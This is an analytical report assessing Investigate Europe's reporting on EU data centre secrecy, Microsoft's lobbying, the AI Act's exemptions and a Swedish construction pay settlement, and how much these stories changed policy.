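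So the lobbyists almost certainly supplied the wording. It is less certain that they changed the Commission's mind, because officials who already wanted secrecy might just have found the lobbyists' draft convenient. Even if so, the lobbying probably made the secrecy broader and harder to challenge.

Microsoft and the trade associations DigitalEurope and Video Games Europe all asked for the clause, but Microsoft belongs to both associations, so the three requests weren't independent. Campaigners call the text "the Microsoft amendment", although the matching submissions don't show whether Microsoft or DigitalEurope wrote it.

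The companies also made their case in a public consultation, through which the EU invites lobbying. The criticism of the Commission is stronger, because it adopted a blanket rule that the directive didn't require.

### Would operators stop reporting?

People close to the Commission told the reporters that it also wanted secrecy because it feared operators would stop reporting if the figures for each centre became public.

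Compliance is already poor, even though the data is kept secret. Only about 770 data centres had reported, 36% of those that should have (The Journal's version gives 38%), and the Commission considered just 80% of the data accurate and reliable. These figures can't rule out that publication would have made compliance worse, but reporting is a legal duty, and the usual response when companies ignore a legal duty is to enforce it.

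Microsoft said it supported "greater transparency around data centres" and was taking further steps towards openness "while protecting confidential business information". It didn't answer specific questions about its lobbying. DigitalEurope didn't respond to the reporters.

### Is the clause legal?

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees compliance with the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Another, Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considered the clause "clearly in violation".

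Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam explained that authorities should decide what deserves protection "on a case-by-case basis", whereas the clause presumes that everything does. The clause also poses a problem under EU law, because a delegated act can't contradict the law it supplements. The directive makes publication the rule and secrecy the exception, and AlgorithmWatch argues that the clause reverses this.

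The scholars seem to have the better argument, though parts of it are open to dispute. The convention protects access to information on emissions more strongly than access to other environmental information, and a court might not treat electricity or water use as an emission. The Commission could also argue that officials may still weigh the public interest despite the clause. Its own email makes that defence harder because it contains a reminder to keep everything confidential.

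### Faster building permits

Schmidt and Joyner also described lobbying over building permits. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a law to speed up environmental assessments of large construction projects, including many data centres. It would set deadlines for the authorities and limit consultation with local communities to 90 days. Ioannis Agapakis, a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth, warned that people could miss their chance to identify serious problems.

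A document Investigate Europe obtained through a freedom of information request shows that Microsoft met an EU official in late October and called for "capping deadlines". The company also told the Commission by email that it had "a set of concrete proposals". Microsoft and Amazon had both publicly praised the Spanish region of Aragón for handling environmental paperwork through a single office.

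This evidence is weaker than that on the confidentiality clause. It shows that Microsoft had access and wanted something similar to what the Commission proposed, but the reporters found no copied text. The proposal was part of a wider effort to cut red tape, covered far more than data centres, and came only about two months after the meeting. The Commission might well have proposed the same deadlines even if Microsoft had never asked.

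### Reporters and campaigners

In the April article, Schmidt and Joyner quoted Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory as an outside expert. Vranken called the copying "shocking" and said he had never seen such a striking example. The article's list of media partners doesn't include his organisation.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, instead presents the comparison of the texts as joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory, whose results Investigate Europe "also published". Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, a May 2026 article about a letter from members of the European Parliament, lists Corporate Europe Observatory among the partners that revealed the copying.

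It is unclear from these accounts who noticed the match first. If AlgorithmWatch is right, Vranken was commenting in April on his own organisation's research, and readers mistook his reaction for an outsider's. Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted a particular outcome, and told the Commission in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) to "delete the copy-pasted Microsoft amendment".

None of this affects the main finding, since readers can check the submission against the regulation themselves. Investigate Europe also added its own evidence, including the scholars' opinions and the document on permits. The undisclosed link matters more for claims readers have to take on trust, such as how unusual the case is. Reporters often work with campaigners, who have time to read consultation papers that newsrooms ignore, and there is nothing wrong with that. But Schmidt and Joyner should have told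 readers in April that Vranken's organisation was a partner.

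## What has the reporting changed?

Investigate Europe's reporting has given politicians and campaigners material they could use, but it doesn't appear to have changed any of the EU technology rules it criticised. There is fairly good evidence that other organisations used the reporting and that politicians reacted to it. The evidence that it changed any rules is weak, and the readership figures are incomplete.

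### Readership

Investigate Europe counted 408,513 page views on its website in 2025, about 1,100 a day. Someone who opens five articles adds five page views, so the website had fewer readers than page views. Investigate Europe also had about 9,700 newsletter subscribers and some 38,000 followers on social media.

The total audience was almost certainly much larger than Investigate Europe's own count, which leaves out people who read the stories in partner outlets, such as readers of the AI Act story in Il Fatto Quotidiano. Outlets in 25 countries carried the 2025 investigations, and the partners included The Guardian and The Irish Times. The annual report has no audience figures for the partners, so the total is unknown. The published figures also cover all seven of the year's investigations, so they don't show how many people read about the AI Act.

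### Use by campaigners and researchers

Six days after the AI Act story came out, The Good Lobby (2025), a European civil society organisation, published an article based on it, naming Investigate Europe as the source. The article covered the national security exemption, emotion recognition, biometric sorting and companies' classification of their own systems.

The Good Lobby brought the findings to more people, but nobody had checked them against the law, and it repeated the reporters' mistakes. It wrote that police could now circumvent "the prohibition on the use of AI in public spaces", which the Act doesn't contain, and that they would be free to use biometric sorting on anyone.

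The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that collects reports about companies' effects on human rights, was more careful. It posted an excerpt from the article by Investigate Europe (2025) under its own headline, which said governments had "allegedly" lobbied to dilute the Act. The Coreper minutes leave little doubt that governments lobbied, so "allegedly" would have suited the claim that the lobbying succeeded better.

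SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, also cites the data centre finding in its analysis *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* as evidence that the market's secrecy is deliberate. The reference is one sentence in a long argument about who owns Europe's data centres, and SOMO would probably have reached the same conclusions without it.

### Questions in France and Greece

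According to the annual report, the AI Act findings "prompted a parliamentary debate" in France within days, but the official record of the Assemblée nationale shows a single question to the government. Ugo Bernalicis asked about France's lobbying on 29 January 2025, a week after publication, and the foreign minister defended the lobbying. Bernalicis credited Disclose twice and did not mention Investigate Europe.

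The claim is still fair in substance, because Disclose was Investigate Europe's French media partner. Politicians tend to cite the outlet they have read, which under Investigate Europe's model is usually a national one, so searching parliamentary records for the organisation's name would miss some of its influence.

The claim about Greece is harder to assess. The annual report says that journalists repeatedly pressed the prime minister's spokesperson to explain why the government had sided with France on the use of AI by police and immigration authorities. The claim is plausible because Greece had asked for an explicit exclusion of prisons and border zones. But the report doesn't date the questions, name the journalists or give the spokesperson's answer, and Investigate Europe has an interest in showing donors that its work matters.

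A bill from April 2025 gives some idea of the findings' reach in France. Members of La France insoumise, including Bernalicis, proposed to ban facial recognition. The bill's only article would prohibit anyone from installing, activating or using the technology to identify a person, even with that person's consent. The ban would apply to the French police even where the AI Act exempts them.

The bill's sponsors didn't cite the January findings, although these would clearly have been useful to them. In *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*, Martin, Panot and colleagues (2025) mention that the French government actively argued for national security exceptions to the AI Act, but they give no source and don't quote the documents. They do cite a November 2023 Disclose investigation, which revealed that the national police had used Briefcam, Israeli video analysis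 software with facial recognition, since 2015 without telling the data protection authority. Illegal use of the software by French police was probably a stronger argument for a French ban than ambassadors' statements in Brussels. The sponsors might well have written the same bill if Investigate Europe had never published its findings.

### The AI Act's contested provisions

The investigation appeared almost six months after the AI Act entered into force, too late to affect the negotiations it described. Removing an exemption by then required a new EU law.

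The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments to the Act, was an opportunity for the reporting to affect the law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, and the Council and Parliament settled their positions in March 2026. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June.

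The deal did change the list of prohibited uses, but on a subject the investigation hadn't covered. The text that Parliament adopted, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements* (2026), bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

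The recitals explaining the changes to Article 5 deal only with these additions, which suggests that the negotiators did not change the existing police exceptions. Despite the new ban, the recitals also allow police to use AI to produce or alter abuse material for criminal investigations where national law permits it.

In the package, the Commission also proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems in the European database if they decide themselves that the systems aren't high-risk. Without an entry, outsiders would find it much harder to learn of such a decision, let alone challenge it. The proposal therefore made Investigate Europe's criticism of self-classification more pressing than it had been in January 2025.

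Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of comments from February 2026, in which most governments wanted to keep the duty and only France explicitly supported abolishing it. France had also sought looser rules in 2022, when eight governments backed its position on national security, but this time it was nearly alone. Abolition was unlikely to survive the trilogue with so little support.

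There is little reason to credit Investigate Europe with that majority. Agence Europe's account doesn't mention the investigation, although governments would be unlikely to cite an article that accused them of secret lobbying. Critics of the proposal also had a newer and more specific source from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had shown a month earlier that an industry association asked for exactly this change. Governments also had their own reasons, since Agence Europe describes a general wish among them to regain control over the sensitive parts of the text.

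### The data centre rule

The data centre story came out at a much better time. The European Commission (2026) was already revising the 2024 rule and had opened a consultation on its draft on 27 March. When Schmidt and Joyner reported three weeks later that the confidentiality clause closely followed a lobbyists' proposal, opponents could ask the Commission to remove the clause from the new version.

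On 19 May, thirty-five members of the European Parliament, including Alexandra Geese from Germany and Lynn Boylan from Ireland, wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall. Their letter asked the Commission to "delete Microsoft's amendment", Investigate Europe reported the next day. They also asked whether the Commission had done a legal analysis of the clause.

The letter is the best evidence that the reporting influenced politicians. It cited the investigation, relied on the ten legal scholars the reporters had consulted, and referred to the internal email telling national authorities to keep the data confidential. The members could hardly have written it in that form without the April article.

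But the Commission kept the clause. It had planned to adopt the revised rule by the end of June but did not publish the adopted version until September, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) shows. That gave it five months after the article to reconsider, and it used some of this time to rewrite other parts of the rule. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the March and July drafts, lists changes to how operators measure energy and water and a new place for nuclear power on the label, but no changes concerning confidentiality.

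The revised rule does make some information about individual sites public. Every data centre above a certain size will get a public label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G, with the first labels issued by August 2027. The confidentiality clause exempts the information on the label. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the Commission had already put that exemption in its March draft, before the investigation appeared, so the reporting can't have caused it.

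The label also omits what neighbours would most want to know, which is how much water a site will take from the local supply. The water grade depends on how many litres a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Under the July draft, a site needs 0.1 litres or less for an A and gets a G above 1 litre. A very large data centre whose computers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year, at 0.1 litres each, would get an A while taking in 100 million litres. A small site whose computers use ten million kilowatt-hours a year, at 1.1 litres each, would get a G while taking in 11 million litres. The grades are still useful for comparing how well operators run their sites.

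Opponents then tried two other routes. Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the new rule, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. On its campaign page *Write to MEPs* (2026), WeMove Europe asked supporters to lobby members of Parliament's industry committee before the 9 November deadline, and singled out Article 5(5), the confidentiality clause. WeMove Europe overstated its case when it said data centres could keep their environmental impact "completely secret", because the labels will be public.

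Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members, or 361 votes, to object to a delegated act, and only 35 had signed the letter. It can only reject the act as a whole, so members who disliked the secrecy would have had to reject the labels too. It is unclear whether any objection reached a vote.

The other route was a legal complaint. On 30 September, Lighthouse Reports, another non-profit investigative newsroom, published *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). It argued that the Commission was breaching the convention by withholding each data centre's real figures on energy, water and waste heat. Stanciuc (2026) covered the filing for a technology news site in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*.

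The scholars in the April investigation had cited the same convention. But Lighthouse Reports investigated separately, with its own partners, so the complaint is at most partly a result of Investigate Europe's work. If the complaint succeeds, it will be hard to say how much credit each newsroom deserves.

The AI Act story led to a question about a finished law. Better timing helped the data centre story, which led to a specific request on a text that the Commission could still change. The Commission refused the request, even though reporters had shown where the wording came from and scholars had called it probably illegal.

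### The pay settlement in Sweden

Of Investigate Europe's stories, the one most clearly associated with a change in conduct is a five-month investigation into working conditions at data centre building sites, published on 30 October 2026. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) described injuries, poor housing and unpaid wages among migrant workers.

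On the same day, Investigate Europe announced that workers at a Microsoft site in Sweden had been "awarded €1.3m amid Investigate Europe exposé of labour violations". By using "amid", it linked the two events without claiming that one caused the other. "Awarded" is less careful because it suggests a court ruling, when this was a settlement between a union and a building contractor.

Members of Solidariska byggare, a construction union within the syndicalist federation SAC, had approved the deal on 25 October, five days before the investigation came out. The contractor, Benbau, agreed to pay 15 million kronor in missing wages and damages. Lundegård (2026) reports in *Kollektivavtal på Microsoftbygge* that the deal also raised pay to 260 kronor an hour and let workers save up time for longer trips home. The deal covers about 200 employees.

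Union bargaining explains most of this, and could explain all of it. The two sides had negotiated for several months. Hästbacka's *Landmark Collective Agreement for Migrant Workers* (2026) reports that the workers won the agreement under threat of a strike, and that the union has recovered unpaid wages before by suing contractors and blockading their sites. Hästbacka is a member of SAC and has reason to credit the union, but Direkte Aktion's *Syndikalistische Bauarbeiter:innen stimmten für historischen Tarifvertrag* (2026) also describes months of talks and a unanimous vote. The union's own statement, SAC Syndikalisterna's *Syndikalisterna tecknar historiskt kollektivavtal för migrantarbetare vid serverhallsbygge*, mentions Investigate Europe only as having covered the event.

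The reporting could have helped before publication. The five months of reporting would have overlapped with at least part of the negotiations, and a contractor that knows journalists are asking about unpaid wages has a reason to settle before the story appears. There is no direct evidence that Benbau reasoned this way. The case would be much stronger if a message from the company mentioned the reporters, or if a union negotiator said their questions had changed the company's position.
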